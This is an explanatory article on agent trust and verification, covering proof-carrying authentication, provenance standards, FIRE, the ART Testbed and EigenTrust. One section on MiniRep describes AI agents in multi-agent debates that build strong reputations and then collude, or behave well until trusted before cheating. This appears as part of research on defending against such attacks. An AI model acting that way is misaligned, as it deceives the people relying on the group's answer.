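Real RDF uses identifiers that look like web addresses, because words are ambiguous. In the article's example, a company hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The "addresses" in the company's database are where it sends bills, and many are post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. With separate identifiers for billing addresses and street addresses, the clowns' software would not have confused the two.

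Programs also needed ontologies, files that define how terms relate to one another and give rules for drawing conclusions. An ontology might contain the rule that if a city is in a state, any address in that city is also in that state. A program could then work out that Cornell University, which is in Ithaca, has an address in New York State, even if no page included that fact. A proof in this scheme is a list of such steps, starting from published triples.

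### Proof-carrying authentication

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, directed the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the Web's technical standards. In March 2000 he and his colleague Dan Connolly found a security paper that seemed to do what they wanted. Connolly read it quickly and concluded in an email that "the only stuff left is engineering", and Berners-Lee (2000) forwarded the email to others. A year later Hendler (2001) passed on the recommendation in *Proof carrying code and proofs*.

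Normally a server receives a client's credentials and works out whether they are sufficient. *Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) instead makes the client construct a proof that they are, and the server only checks it. Appel and Felten chose this design because they wrote their access rules in a logic so expressive that no procedure can decide in every case whether credentials are sufficient.

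The premises are signed statements. If the signature on a statement *S* passes the check with the public key *K*, the server may write down:

*K* says *S*

This records that the holder of the matching private key approved *S*. It does not assert *S* itself.

Suppose the potter gives students ten percent off, and a student called Rita wants to buy a bowl. Rita's agent has two signed statements. In one, her university states that the holder of Rita's public key, *R*, is a student. In the other, the potter's shop states its discount policy. The university's public key is *U* and the potter's is *P*. The proof below uses the logic of Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, who turned the idea into working software:

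1. *U* says student(*R*). The university's signature establishes this.
2. *P* says: for every key *x*, if *U* says student(*x*), then discount(*x*). The potter's signature establishes this.
3. *P* says: if *U* says student(*R*), then discount(*R*). This is line 2 with Rita's key in place of *x*.
4. *P* says (*U* says student(*R*)). This follows from line 1, because in this logic every key also "says" whatever is true.
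5. *P* says discount(*R*). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by the rule that if *K* says "*F* implies *G*" and *K* says *F*, then *K* says *G*.

The shop's program checks the two signatures and confirms that each later line follows from earlier ones. It never has to contact the university.

To keep anyone else from reusing a copied proof, the server in Bauer and colleagues' system generates a random session number and includes it in the statement that the client must prove. The client usually has to sign part of that statement with its own private key, and the signature becomes another premise in the proof.

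The main example is a student, Alice, who wants to see the answers to a midterm exam. Her professor has restricted the page to students on the course and closed it until 8 p.m. Alice's software requests the page and gets back a statement to prove. It tries and fails, so it fetches the access rule from the server, estimates the time on the server's clock, and fails again. The rule mentions the registrar's key, which includes a web address where the registrar publishes signed statements. The software finds one there confirming that Alice is on the course until the end of the semester, so it can now complete the proof.

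A dishonest client could list the conclusion it needs as an axiom, so the server rejects all axioms except those about signatures and the current time, which it verifies and inserts itself. The server also checks that the client has proved the right statement, since the client might send a valid proof of something else.

### Why checking is easier than finding

In *The Semantic Web as a language of logic*, Berners-Lee (1998) had proposed the same division of labour for the whole web. He envisaged "a proof validator, not a theorem prover". Programs could find answers by any method, provided they could justify those answers under the same basic rules.

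A checker reads each line once and tests whether it follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. A program looking for a proof has to choose among possible steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences, while the checker reads only five lines. Good search programs skip most dead ends, but in a logic like Appel and Felten's, a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. Bauer and colleagues avoided this by having the client use a small set of rules for which their program could always find a proof if one existed.

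They also measured how long Alice would wait for her page, though without the time restriction:

| Situation | Time to get the page |
|---|---|
| The page has no access control | 0.05 seconds |
| Alice has already proved her right in this session | 0.18 seconds |
| Her software has every fact but must build the proof | 0.6 seconds |
| She has used the site before, and one fact is missing | 1.0 second |
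| Neither side has stored anything | 3.2 seconds |

In the third case, building the proof took 270 milliseconds. The request carrying the proof took 330 milliseconds, compared with 175 for a request that needed none, so sending and checking the proof added about 155. This is less than one might expect from the theory, but the proof was short, and both sides used a general-purpose logic program much heavier than either needed. Building a proof also took longer as Alice's software collected more facts. If her right to see the page had depended on a longer chain of people, each delegating authority to the next, every extra link would have added about 0.6 seconds.

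Sending proofs with claims also reduces the work of a busy server, because thousands of clients can each search for their own proof. The server can reject a bad proof without working out whether a good one exists.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Rita's proof ends with "*P* says discount(*R*)". The potter decides who gets her discount, so her signed policy is enough to make Rita eligible. This is why proofs suit access control so well. But a signature can't make it true that Ms. Cook is in Johannesburg. The service can prove that a company's website lists her there and that the other details match. Even so, a valid proof can give the wrong answer if the website is two years out of date.

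Outdated premises can cause problems in access control too. If Rita leaves university in March but her signed statement is valid until June, she can keep proving her right to the discount until then. Line 1 remains correct, since the university did sign it. The university could issue statements that last only a week, but then Rita's agent would have to keep fetching new ones.

With a proof, the receiver at least knows what to doubt. Your agent can consider whether one company keeps its staff page up to date, rather than whether the service is good at finding people. Berners-Lee and colleagues recognised that the agent would still have to ask whether the page was current, and wrote that agents should be sceptical of what they read until they had checked the sources.

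In his 1998 note, Berners-Lee suggested that a program that runs into a contradiction might stop trusting information from the same source or public key. This rule is crude because the program would distrust an exchange-rate site that misplaced one decimal point as much as a site that lied every day, and would keep trusting a liar that never contradicted itself.

### Recording the reasoning in Inference Web

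Most answers on the web come from databases, search engines and programs that extract facts from text, rather than from formal logic. Deborah McGuinness and Paulo Pinheiro da Silva built Inference Web at Stanford to make such answers easier to examine. Their paper *Infrastructure for Web Explanations* gives the example of a program that recommends a wine. Before following the advice, a user may want to know whether it came from a wine writer or from a shop trying to clear its stock.

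Inference Web stores this information in the Proof Markup Language (PML). Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes, in *A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services*, describe what a PML record contains for each step:

- the conclusion, and the language that expresses it
- the rule that produced it, and the earlier conclusions to which the program applied that rule
- the program that took the step, and the date
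- the source, if the program took the statement directly from somewhere else

In one example, a wine program works out that Tony's Specialty is a seafood dish because it contains crab, and crab is a kind of seafood. The program then suggests white wine, which its knowledge base recommends with seafood. If a diner questions the choice, another program can follow the record of this reasoning back to the original statements and list their sources. It might report that the answer depended on exactly two knowledge bases, both updated within the past week.

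Each conclusion has its own web address, so an agent can use another agent's conclusion in its own proof and link to the reasoning behind it, or fetch only a few steps of a proof that has thousands. PML can also store several independent justifications for one conclusion, which would help an agent that trusted only one of the sources.

This flexibility makes some of the records harder to check. PML lets a program label a step as the work of an "unregistered" rule, which means nobody has documented it. It also allows rules whose conditions it cannot fully express, and Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues had not yet built a way to check these. If a program extracts the word "crab" from a menu, the record can identify the program and the menu, but the receiver may have to read the menu to check that the program was right. So some PML "proofs" are more like an audit trail than like Rita's five lines.

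### W3C PROV

PROV, which W3C published in April 2013, is a standard way to record where something came from, without the formal logic. Pinheiro da Silva co-edited an earlier report that shaped it, and McGuinness belonged to the group that wrote it. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) lists four of the twelve PROV documents as full W3C standards and the rest as notes.

The vocabulary in W3C's *PROV-DM* covers entities, such as a file or a figure; activities, which use or produce entities; and "agents", which here means whoever bears responsibility. If the potter's exchange-rate site rounds a central bank's figure, its record might include these lines:

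wasDerivedFrom(*rounded rate*, *central bank's rate*)

wasGeneratedBy(*rounded rate*, *rounding*)

wasAssociatedWith(*rounding*, *rate site*)

A program can check such a record for internal contradictions, such as the site using the bank's figure before the bank produced it. But the record does not have to specify how the site rounds, so the potter's agent may not be able to repeat the calculation. PROV also does not require anyone to sign the record, although a publisher can add a signature by other means. An agent can also look for information about where the record itself came from, since PROV lets one record describe the origin of another.

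### Why few websites sent proofs

Developers built parts of the 2001 plan, but these fell far short of a web on which any agent could ask any service for a proof. Bauer and colleagues' software worked with ordinary browsers and an ordinary web server. Two Semantic Web agents used Inference Web in 2003, and four used it a year later. *Explaining Answers from the Semantic Web* (McGuinness and Pinheiro, 2004) also mentioned several projects for US defence and intelligence research agencies. By 2008, according to *Inference Web in Action* (2008), projects were using PML to explain the behaviour of software agents and the extraction of facts from text.

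In 2001, the Scientific American article claimed that some programs could already exchange proofs. Five years later, in *ACL 2 seminar at U.T. Austin*, Connolly (2006) called exchanging proofs in N3, his group's notation, "no longer a completely hypothetical problem". His first examples with Inference Web and another reasoning program had just begun to work. He was also unsure how N3 handled words like "every" in some positions, a weakness in a language for proofs.

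The standards were also unfinished. Greaves (2008) lists a proof language and a trust language among the elements of DAML, a US military research programme that supported the Semantic Web. W3C adopted the programme's ontology language, OWL, in 2004 but never issued a standard for proofs. W3C's description of the Policy Aware Web, a project involving Berners-Lee and Connolly, mentions a way to exchange rules "and, eventually proofs".

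Website operators had little reason to take part. In *Semantic Web Ontologies*, Norvig (2006) called this a chicken-and-egg problem because nobody wants to build tools for information that isn't there or publish information that no tool can use. Norvig, then Google's director of search quality, had looked for Semantic Web files and found about 200,000, or 0.005 percent of the web. He added that people who published such data described the same things in competing ways.

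This shortage probably hurt proofs more than search. A proof fails if even one premise is missing, as happened twice with Alice's software, while a search engine can still return something useful when half the relevant pages are missing.

In July 2006 Norvig put his doubts to Berners-Lee in person, after Berners-Lee had spoken at an artificial intelligence conference in Boston. Montfort (2006), who was in the audience, recalls three objections in *Google's Norvig Questions Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web*. A news report that Thakker copied to a W3C mailing list identifies them as incompetence, competition and deception. Norvig was referring to the incompetence of ordinary site owners, millions of whom "can't configure a server". His objection about competition was that a market leader sees no reason to adopt a standard that would help its rivals.

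Berners-Lee agreed that deception was a problem, but replied that the Semantic Web was partly about identifying who had supplied information and why anyone should trust it. Signatures and proofs can show an agent which party supplied a false premise, but they don't help it spot the falsehood the first time, and they don't stop the same party from returning with a new key.

Even honest parties may have no authority in common. The potter's shop could check Rita's proof because the potter had put the university's key in her policy. To serve students from every university, she would need thousands of keys, or somebody she trusted to vouch for the universities. Lesniewski-Laas, Ford and colleagues (2007) later built Alpaca, a system based on proof-carrying authorization, to deal with this kind of problem. They blamed the disappointing record of earlier key systems partly on organisations trusting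 incompatible authorities. Alpaca lets one organisation's system accept credentials from another's, but somebody still has to decide which ones to accept.

Developers also complained about the format. At Connolly's seminar, one listener who promoted the Semantic Web told him that RDF's standard syntax was a "deal-killer" every time. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues expected many users to be unable or unwilling to read proofs, so they offered a list of sources instead. In a scene from the Scientific American article, an agent books a physiotherapist who is missing from the insurer's list and offers to explain how it verified the coverage. Pete, the patient's son, mutters "Spare me the details," but looks at them later that night.

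### Proofs that a program ran correctly

Two newer methods, both of which Hu and Rong classify as proof, let a provider show that it ran a particular program. In a zero-knowledge proof of computation, the provider does this without revealing private inputs. It converts the run into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step was correct, then encodes them as polynomials and commits to the polynomials so that it can't change them. The checker tests the equations between the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the degree is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false equation passes with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³³. For a long computation, checking the proof takes far less work than running the program again, but producing it takes far more.

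Hardware attestation relies on the processor's manufacturer instead. The processor runs the program in an isolated area, computes a hash of its code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The caller checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. This could fill a gap in ANS, which does not check whether an agent is running its registered version. But anyone who extracted the key could sign a hash for a program that never ran. ERC-8004, a public register of ratings for AI agents, has a Validation Registry that can record the results of either kind of check. If the potter's translator used one of these methods, her agent could confirm which program had translated the contract, but that program might still have mistranslated fourteen days as forty.

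## The ART Testbed, where agents bought opinions from one another

The potter's agent gains little from knowing which program translated a contract unless it also knows how good that program is. A trust model is a procedure for estimating a provider's quality, usually from its past performance. By the mid-2000s researchers had published many trust models, but most teams tested their own in their own simulations, so it was hard to tell which worked best. In the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed, agents with different models competed for money in the same game. FIRE, a leading model of the time, is a good example of what researchers expected to work.

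### FIRE's four sources

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, introduced FIRE, whose name combines *fides*, Latin for trust, with "reputation". It uses four kinds of evidence about a provider:

- the agent's own ratings of its past dealings with the provider
- rules that the agent's owner has written about roles, for example that agents with the same owner are always honest
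- ratings from witnesses, which the agent finds through its acquaintances and their acquaintances
- references, which are signed ratings that the provider has collected from past clients and shows to new ones

The new idea was references, which the agent gets directly from the provider. A provider will show only its best ones, so they probably exaggerate how good it is. But the agent can use them on its first day in the market, without having to look for witnesses.

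Each rating runs from −1 to +1 and covers one aspect of the service, such as quality or honesty. For each source, FIRE computes a trust value, which is a weighted average of the ratings. In the published tests a rating's weight halved every five rounds. FIRE also computes how reliable that average is, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the settings used in the tests, the formula comes to this:

*reliability* = (1 − 0.5ᵂ) × (1 − *D*/2)

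Here *W* is the total weight of the ratings, and *D* is their average distance from the trust value. One fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, and three identical ones give 0.875. If a provider's ratings are split evenly between +1 and −1, the second factor is still 0.5, so FIRE is fairly lenient towards erratic providers.

To combine the four sources, FIRE multiplies each reliability by a coefficient that the owner sets. Huynh and colleagues chose 2 for own experience and for rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. Suppose the potter's agent has just used a translator for the first time and found the work mediocre, while the witnesses are fairly positive and the references glow:

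| Source | Trust value | Reliability | Coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Rules | none apply | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Witnesses | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| References | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The overall value is (1.00 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.9) / 2.25, or about 0.48. Without the coefficients it would be 0.63, mostly because of the references.

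### FIRE against SPORAS

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 unpredictable. Each trust model had 500 consumers that used it to choose providers. A consumer gained between −10 and +10 from each job, and service quality fell if the provider was far away.

FIRE's main rival was SPORAS, the rating system that starts every newcomer on a low score. By the tenth job, consumers using FIRE gained 5.53 on average and those using SPORAS 3.62. Consumers that chose at random did worst. FIRE also used far fewer ratings, about 3 per decision after ten rounds compared with nearly 16 for SPORAS. SPORAS treated everyone's ratings the same, although a provider that served a nearby consumer well might serve a distant one badly. FIRE gave more weight to the consumer's own experience, which already reflected its distance from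 the provider.

The gap widened when the market kept changing. In one test, providers and consumers came and went and moved around, and providers became better or worse. Consumers using FIRE still gained between 4 and 5 per job, while those using SPORAS did no better than consumers choosing at random.

References made the most difference early on. With them, consumers averaged 5.92 on their eighth job, compared with 1.80 for consumers that had only their own experience and witnesses. However, every agent in these simulations reported honestly, which Huynh and colleagues admit is unrealistic for an open market. A bad translator could sign its own references under invented names. Huynh's doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), finished a few months later, added a way to estimate how credible witnesses and referees are.

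### The appraisal game

*A Demonstration of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed*, by Fullam, Klos and colleagues, describes a game in which each agent appraises paintings for clients and may buy "possibly false or inaccurate" opinions from its competitors. The researchers planned to release the software in July 2005 and hold a competition a year later.

The paintings come from ten eras, and each agent is better at appraising some eras than others. In every round the simulator sends each agent some clients, who pay $100 per appraisal. The agent can spend any amount to form its own opinion. It can also buy a competitor's opinion for $10 or a reputation report for $1. The report is a number between 0 and 1 that is supposed to show how good a third agent is at a given era. The seller may lie in either case, or take the money for an opinion and send nothing.

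The agent then tells the simulator how much weight to give each opinion, and the simulator computes the final appraisal. Agents with more accurate appraisals get more clients in the next round. The agent with the most money at the end wins.

An honest opinion is right on average, but it has a random error. As a fraction of the painting's value, the error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of

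*s* + 0.5/*C*

where *C* is the amount spent on the opinion and *s* depends on how well the agent knows the era, with a lower *s* for greater expertise. Spending more reduces only the second term. An agent with an *s* of 0.5 that spends $4 has a typical error of 62.5 percent. Another $10 would reduce that to about 54 percent. If it instead spent the $10 on the opinion of an equally good and honest competitor and averaged the two, the typical error would fall to 44 percent.

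### How IAM weighted opinions

IAM, from the University of Southampton, won the 2006 competition. *The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, explains the agent's strategy. The team included Huynh and Jennings, two of FIRE's three designers, but IAM worked quite differently from FIRE.

IAM weighted each opinion by one over the variance of its error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an opinion with twice the typical error gets a quarter of the weight. If the errors are independent and right on average, the variance of the combined appraisal is the sum of each squared weight times the corresponding variance. With weights that add up to 1, that sum is smallest when

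*wᵢ* = (1/*varᵢ*) / (1/*var₁* + 1/*var₂* + … )

Suppose three opinions have typical errors of 30, 10 and 50 percent:

| Opinion | Variance | 1/variance | Weight | Appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM's own | 0.09 | 11.1 | 0.10 | $800 |
| Competitor A | 0.01 | 100 | 0.87 | $1,020 |
| Competitor B | 0.25 | 4 | 0.03 | $1,500 |

If the painting is worth $1,000, the weighted appraisal of about $1,015 is much closer than the simple average of $1,107.

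The variance of the combined appraisal is one over the sum of the third column, or about 0.0087. IAM used this formula to decide which opinions to buy. It started with its own opinion, considered competitors from best to worst, and stopped when another opinion would reduce the variance by less than 15 percent. Here, A's opinion reduces the variance by 90 percent, from 0.09 to 0.009. B's would then reduce it by only another 3.5 percent, so IAM would not have paid $10 for it.

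### Learning who is accurate

The weights depend on the agents' variances, and IAM had only its own. For each competitor and era, it set up a table of 100 possibilities, combining ten levels of expertise with spending from $1 to $10. At first every combination had a probability of 1 percent, which gave all competitors the same expected variance, about 0.58, and so the same weight.

After each round, IAM learned the paintings' true values and calculated how wrong each opinion had been. It then applied Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each combination by how likely that combination made the observed error, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose a competitor's opinion was wrong by 50 percent. If the competitor spent $10 on that opinion, the error is about 47 times as likely with an *s* of 0.5 as with an *s* of 0.1, so even one such opinion is strong evidence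 that the competitor is not an expert.

A competitor's expertise stayed fixed during a game, but the competitor could change how much it spent, so after each update IAM shifted some probability to other spending levels. In Teacy and colleagues' example, a competitor has a 10 percent chance of changing its spending in any round.

This method suited the game well because IAM used the same error formula as the simulator and got the true answer after every round. The potter's agent has neither advantage when it hires a translator, since no formula generates translation errors and the potter may never find out about them.

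### The test for liars

The calculation so far assumes that competitors report their real opinions. To find those that didn't, IAM tested whether an honest agent could plausibly have been so wrong. The worst honest agent would have an *s* of 1 and spend the minimum on its opinions, which Teacy and colleagues say gives a variance of 2.25. Their printed calculation uses a minimum of $0.10, but that would give 36. A variance of 2.25 matches the $1 minimum they use elsewhere in the paper.

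IAM took a competitor's last *k* opinions and computed

*Q* = (sum of the squared errors) / 2.25

with each error again measured as a fraction of the painting's value. If the opinions came from the worst honest agent, *Q* would follow a chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical curve for sums of squared random errors. Suppose a competitor's last five appraisals were each 3.85 times the true value. *Q* is then about 18, which the worst honest agent would reach by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

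Teacy and colleagues treat the position on this curve as a probability of cheating. Above 0.6, IAM ignored a competitor's opinions but kept asking for them, to find out whether it was cheating. Above 0.95, it stopped buying from that competitor. The true probability that an agent is cheating also depends on how common cheats are, which this number doesn't take into account. But the test seldom misidentifies a competent honest agent as a cheat, because such an agent's errors are far smaller than the test allows.

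Smaller lies get through for the same reason. A competitor that inflated every appraisal by 50 percent would have a *Q* of only 0.56 after five opinions. IAM would gradually give that competitor less weight, because the errors would enter its Bayesian calculation. But it would treat them as random noise instead of correcting them by dividing every appraisal by 1.5.

IAM sold honest opinions, spending $4 on each, to encourage repeat business. If it caught a competitor cheating, it retaliated by spending one cent on that competitor's orders. Under the game's formula, the typical error in those opinions was more than 50 times the painting's value.

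### What IAM won by, and what it bought

The competition had 17 entries, according to Teacy and colleagues, although a later paper gives the number as 13. The top five played a final of ten games, each lasting 60 rounds. IAM made an average profit of $131,583 per game, about 28 percent more than the runner-up, Neil, from Nanyang Technological University.

Teacy and colleagues then found something odd in the records. All five finalists had sent more opinions than they had been paid for, and the team couldn't tell whether the testbed or the agents were responsible. They recalculated the profits as if buyers had paid for every opinion:

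| Agent | Official profit | Profit if buyers had paid for every opinion | Share of costs spent on others' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | $131,583 | $131,253 | 59% |
| Neil | $103,023 | $126,113 | 7% |
| Frost | $102,577 | $78,452 | 32% |
| Sabatini | $101,411 | $81,344 | 39% |
| Joey | $92,479 | $113,911 | 0% |

IAM still wins, but by only 4 percent. Teacy and colleagues don't claim these scores are correct, since some of the extra opinions may have been unsolicited. Even so, the 28 percent is weak evidence of how much better IAM's trust model was.

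IAM's purchases provide stronger evidence. It received 10,601 opinions from Sabatini, whose opinions had a mean squared error of 0.41, and fewer than 900 from the other three finalists combined. Joey's opinions had a mean squared error of over 1.3 million. IAM had evidently learned whom to buy from, and its appraisals were the most accurate of the five finalists'.

Reputation reports played almost no part. IAM bought none, even though they cost only $1 each. Neil was the only finalist that bought any, and it spent about 1 percent of its costs on them. Teacy and colleagues give two reasons. First, a game had only five agents, and each could deal with every other in every round, so learning about a competitor directly was as easy as asking someone else. Second, the rules didn't define what the number in a report meant. One agent might base it on the standard deviation of a competitor's errors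 and another on the variance, and a buyer that confused the two would badly misjudge the competitor. IAM sold reports that used its own scale, and sent random numbers to agents it had caught cheating.

They conclude that reputation reports are most useful when direct experience is hard to get and everyone agrees on what the reports mean. They also warn that bought opinions can do more harm than good without proper statistics. They cite as evidence the agents Neil and Joey, which reached the final while buying few or no opinions.

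### Larger games and changing experts

Critics thought the game had too few players to test reputation well. Carbo and Molina-Lopez (2010), in *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)*, call this one of the flaws of the past competitions. Their own agent did the opposite of IAM and asked every other agent for reputation reports, because the reports were so cheap.

The complaint is fair, because agents in the 2006 final had little need for reputation. The five agents met 60 times and learned the truth after each round, so they could judge one another from their own experience. Someone who needs a contract translated twice a year, and can choose from hundreds of translators, has much more to gain from other people's experience. FIRE's simulations, with 100 providers, are closer to that situation, and witnesses and references helped a great deal in them. But those witnesses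 and referees never lied, so neither experiment shows how useful reputation is in a large market with dishonest reports.

The 2007 competition partly addressed the objection. According to *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition* (Lewis, 2007), each game now had 25 to 50 agents, too many for an agent to deal with all of them regularly. Southampton won again, this time by 50 percent. Teacy suggested that the larger field gave their agent more chances to discover reliable competitors. This explanation supports having more sellers of opinions to choose from, but it doesn't show that reputation reports had become more useful.

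Two rules changed in 2008. Carbo and Molina-Lopez explain that asking a seller how certain it was about paintings from a given era became a separate exchange, after which the buyer could decide whether to order and pay for an opinion. The seller chose its own answer, so it could still exaggerate its certainty.

The other change was that an agent's expertise could vary during a game (Carbo and Molina, 2015, *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*). A buyer could no longer assume, as IAM's 2006 model had, that a competitor that had been good at an era would stay good at it. An agent called IAM came eighth out of eleven in 2008, when uno2008 won. The rankings don't show why, and it may have faced better opponents.

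Carbo and Molina also questioned whether winning a competition meant having the best trust model. They reran the games with the original agents and, after each game, replaced the loser with a copy of the winner. Among the 2006 agents, IAM won the first game, but the second game had two IAMs, and Joey won while an IAM came last. Eventually all five players were copies of Joey, which had bought no opinions in the official final. The winners of 2007 and 2008 also lost their lead as copies spread.

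Carbo and Molina conclude that the later winners did well against a variety of agents but badly against copies of themselves. In 2006, however, the first agent to drop out was Sabatini, which had supplied more than nine-tenths of the opinions IAM received in the official final. IAM may have been hurt more by losing its best supplier than by competing against a copy of itself. Either way, a method for choosing good opinions is of little use if no agent in the market has any to sell.

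### MiniRep and debates among AI agents

The same question has come up with AI agents. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer one question, may discuss and revise their answers, and then combine them into a single result. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) argues that an agent's past performance is not, on its own, a safe guide to how much weight its answer should get.

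In one example, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle from its equation. Seven correctly answer (3, −1). The other three have built up excellent records and now agree to answer (3, 1). If each of the three has a weight of 3 and each honest agent has a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7.

IAM could compare every opinion with the painting's true value afterwards. In a debate, the group usually has only its own combined answer, so it can't directly check which agents were right. Zhang and colleagues' system, MiniRep, therefore estimates the quality of each answer before combining them. It checks how well the answer agrees with the others, and a small language model assesses whether it looks correct. Another program checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep uses these results to adjust each agent's historical weight, then selects seven of the ten agents and combines their answers.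 It updates the agents' records only after the result is final.

MiniRep also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same underlying model. Inverse-variance weighting, in the form IAM used, assumes that the errors in different opinions are independent. The ART simulator made them independent, but three copies of one language model may well make the same mistake. Suppose each copy has a variance of 0.09, and a fourth agent, running on a different model, has a variance of 0.04. IAM's formula would give the three copies 57 percent of the weight between them. If they always make the same error, they amount to one opinion and should get only 31 percent. Knowledge-Based Trust, a method for rating websites by their facts, has to deal with the same problem when websites copy one another.

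Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, up to three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three collections: MATH (competition mathematics), GoEmotions (identifying emotions in text) and HumanEval Pro (programming). The tests covered seven kinds of attack, including one in which agents behave well until they have a good reputation and then cheat. The researchers compared MiniRep with seven other methods. One gave every agent an equal vote. Several relied on past performance, including a beta model, which estimates an agent's reliability from its good and bad results.

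| Task and measure | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, correct answers | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| GoEmotions, exact matches | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |
| HumanEval Pro, working programs | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |

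MiniRep clearly leads in mathematics, but the other results are mixed. Its advantage in programming under attack is only 0.23 percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

The rivals' results are more direct evidence of whether past performance is a good basis for weighting opinions. When nobody attacked, the equal vote was the best rival on three of the four measures, so methods that used track records gained nothing there. Under attack, the best rival always used track records. This suggests that records are more useful for limiting the influence of bad agents than for picking out the best of the good ones. The records were fairly weak, though, because they consisted of estimated quality scores. Records based on the true answers, as in ART, might have helped more.

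It is also unclear how much of MiniRep's success comes from reputation. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems, and only MiniRep checked the current answers before combining them, so those checks may account for much of its lead. The main tests also left out the debate. Every method received the same saved first answers, which made the comparison fair but gave malicious agents no chance to persuade the others.

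MiniRep also requires information about which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable where a registry publishes such information, but an operator could register three copies of one model as three different models. The Agent Name Service wouldn't detect the false registration, since it certifies only what an operator declares.

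## EigenTrust and the ranking of peers in a file-sharing network

The finalists in the ART competition could manage without reputation reports because each agent met the other four in every round. In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, such as Gnutella, people's computers, called peers, downloaded songs and programs directly from strangers' and might never meet the same peer twice. Many of the files were fake. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes malicious peers that would answer almost any search with a decoy that did not work or that somebody had tampered with.

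The three Stanford researchers rated peers instead of files because a malicious peer can produce any number of fakes. Their algorithm, EigenTrust, assumes that a peer that supplies genuine files will probably also be honest about other peers. Jøsang's warning that an excellent translator may be a poor judge of other translators applies to this assumption, which one of the attacks below exploits.

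### From one peer's downloads to a shared score

Each peer counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads from every other peer. Peer *i*'s local score for peer *j* is the difference:

*sᵢⱼ* = *sat*(*i*, *j*) − *unsat*(*i*, *j*)

If peers simply added up these scores, a malicious peer could give an accomplice a million. EigenTrust therefore replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the peer's total:

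*cᵢⱼ* = max(*sᵢⱼ*, 0) / Σₖ max(*sᵢₖ*, 0)

Each peer has, in effect, one vote to divide among the others. If its local scores are 6 for one supplier, 2 for another and −3 for a third, its vote splits into 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This discards some information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. The third supplier gets the same share as a stranger, and a peer that has dealt only with mediocre suppliers assigns as much trust in total as one that has dealt with excellent ones.

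To judge a peer that it has never dealt with, peer *i* asks the peers it trusts and weights their answers:

*tᵢₖ* = Σⱼ *cᵢⱼcⱼₖ*

A peer can then ask its friends' friends, and their friends, by repeating the calculation. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, whichever friends it started with, so EigenTrust's scores are global. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

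A group of malicious peers could still trap trust by voting only for one another. EigenTrust counters this with a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and gives them a fixed share of the trust in every round:

***t*** = (1 − *a*)*Cᵀ****t*** + *a****p***

Here ***t*** is the list of scores and *C* is the table of votes. Multiplying ***t*** by *Cᵀ* adds up the votes each peer receives, weighted by the voters' scores. The list ***p*** divides a total of 1 among the pre-trusted peers, and *a* sets how strongly the scores lean towards them. One can picture a walker that usually moves from a peer to one that peer trusts, but with probability *a* jumps to a pre-trusted peer. A peer's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

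Several other peers, called score managers, calculate each peer's score, because a peer could lie about its own. A hash function assigns these managers, and a majority vote settles any disagreement among them.

When several peers offer a file, the downloader picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Always choosing the peer with the highest score would send it almost all the traffic, and it would then collect even more good ratings. The downloader also has a 10 percent chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers can build a record.

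### What one misplaced vote can do

In an example network of five peers, *a* = 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted peer. A trusts B and C equally, and B trusts A. X and Y are false peers that trust only each other. C has had one good download from A and one from X, so it divides its trust equally between them.

B and C each get half of A's vote, so their scores are 0.8 × 0.5 × *t*(A), or 0.4*t*(A). A gets all of B's vote, half of C's and the fixed 0.2:

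*t*(A) = 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.2) × *t*(A) + 0.2 = 0.385

*t*(X) = 0.8 × (0.5*t*(C) + *t*(Y))

*t*(Y) = 0.8*t*(X)

| Peer | Trusts | Score | Score if C trusts only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pre-trusted | B and C | 0.385 | 0.556 |
| B | A | 0.154 | 0.222 |
| C | A and X | 0.154 | 0.222 |
| X, false | Y | 0.171 | 0 |
| Y, false | X | 0.137 | 0 |

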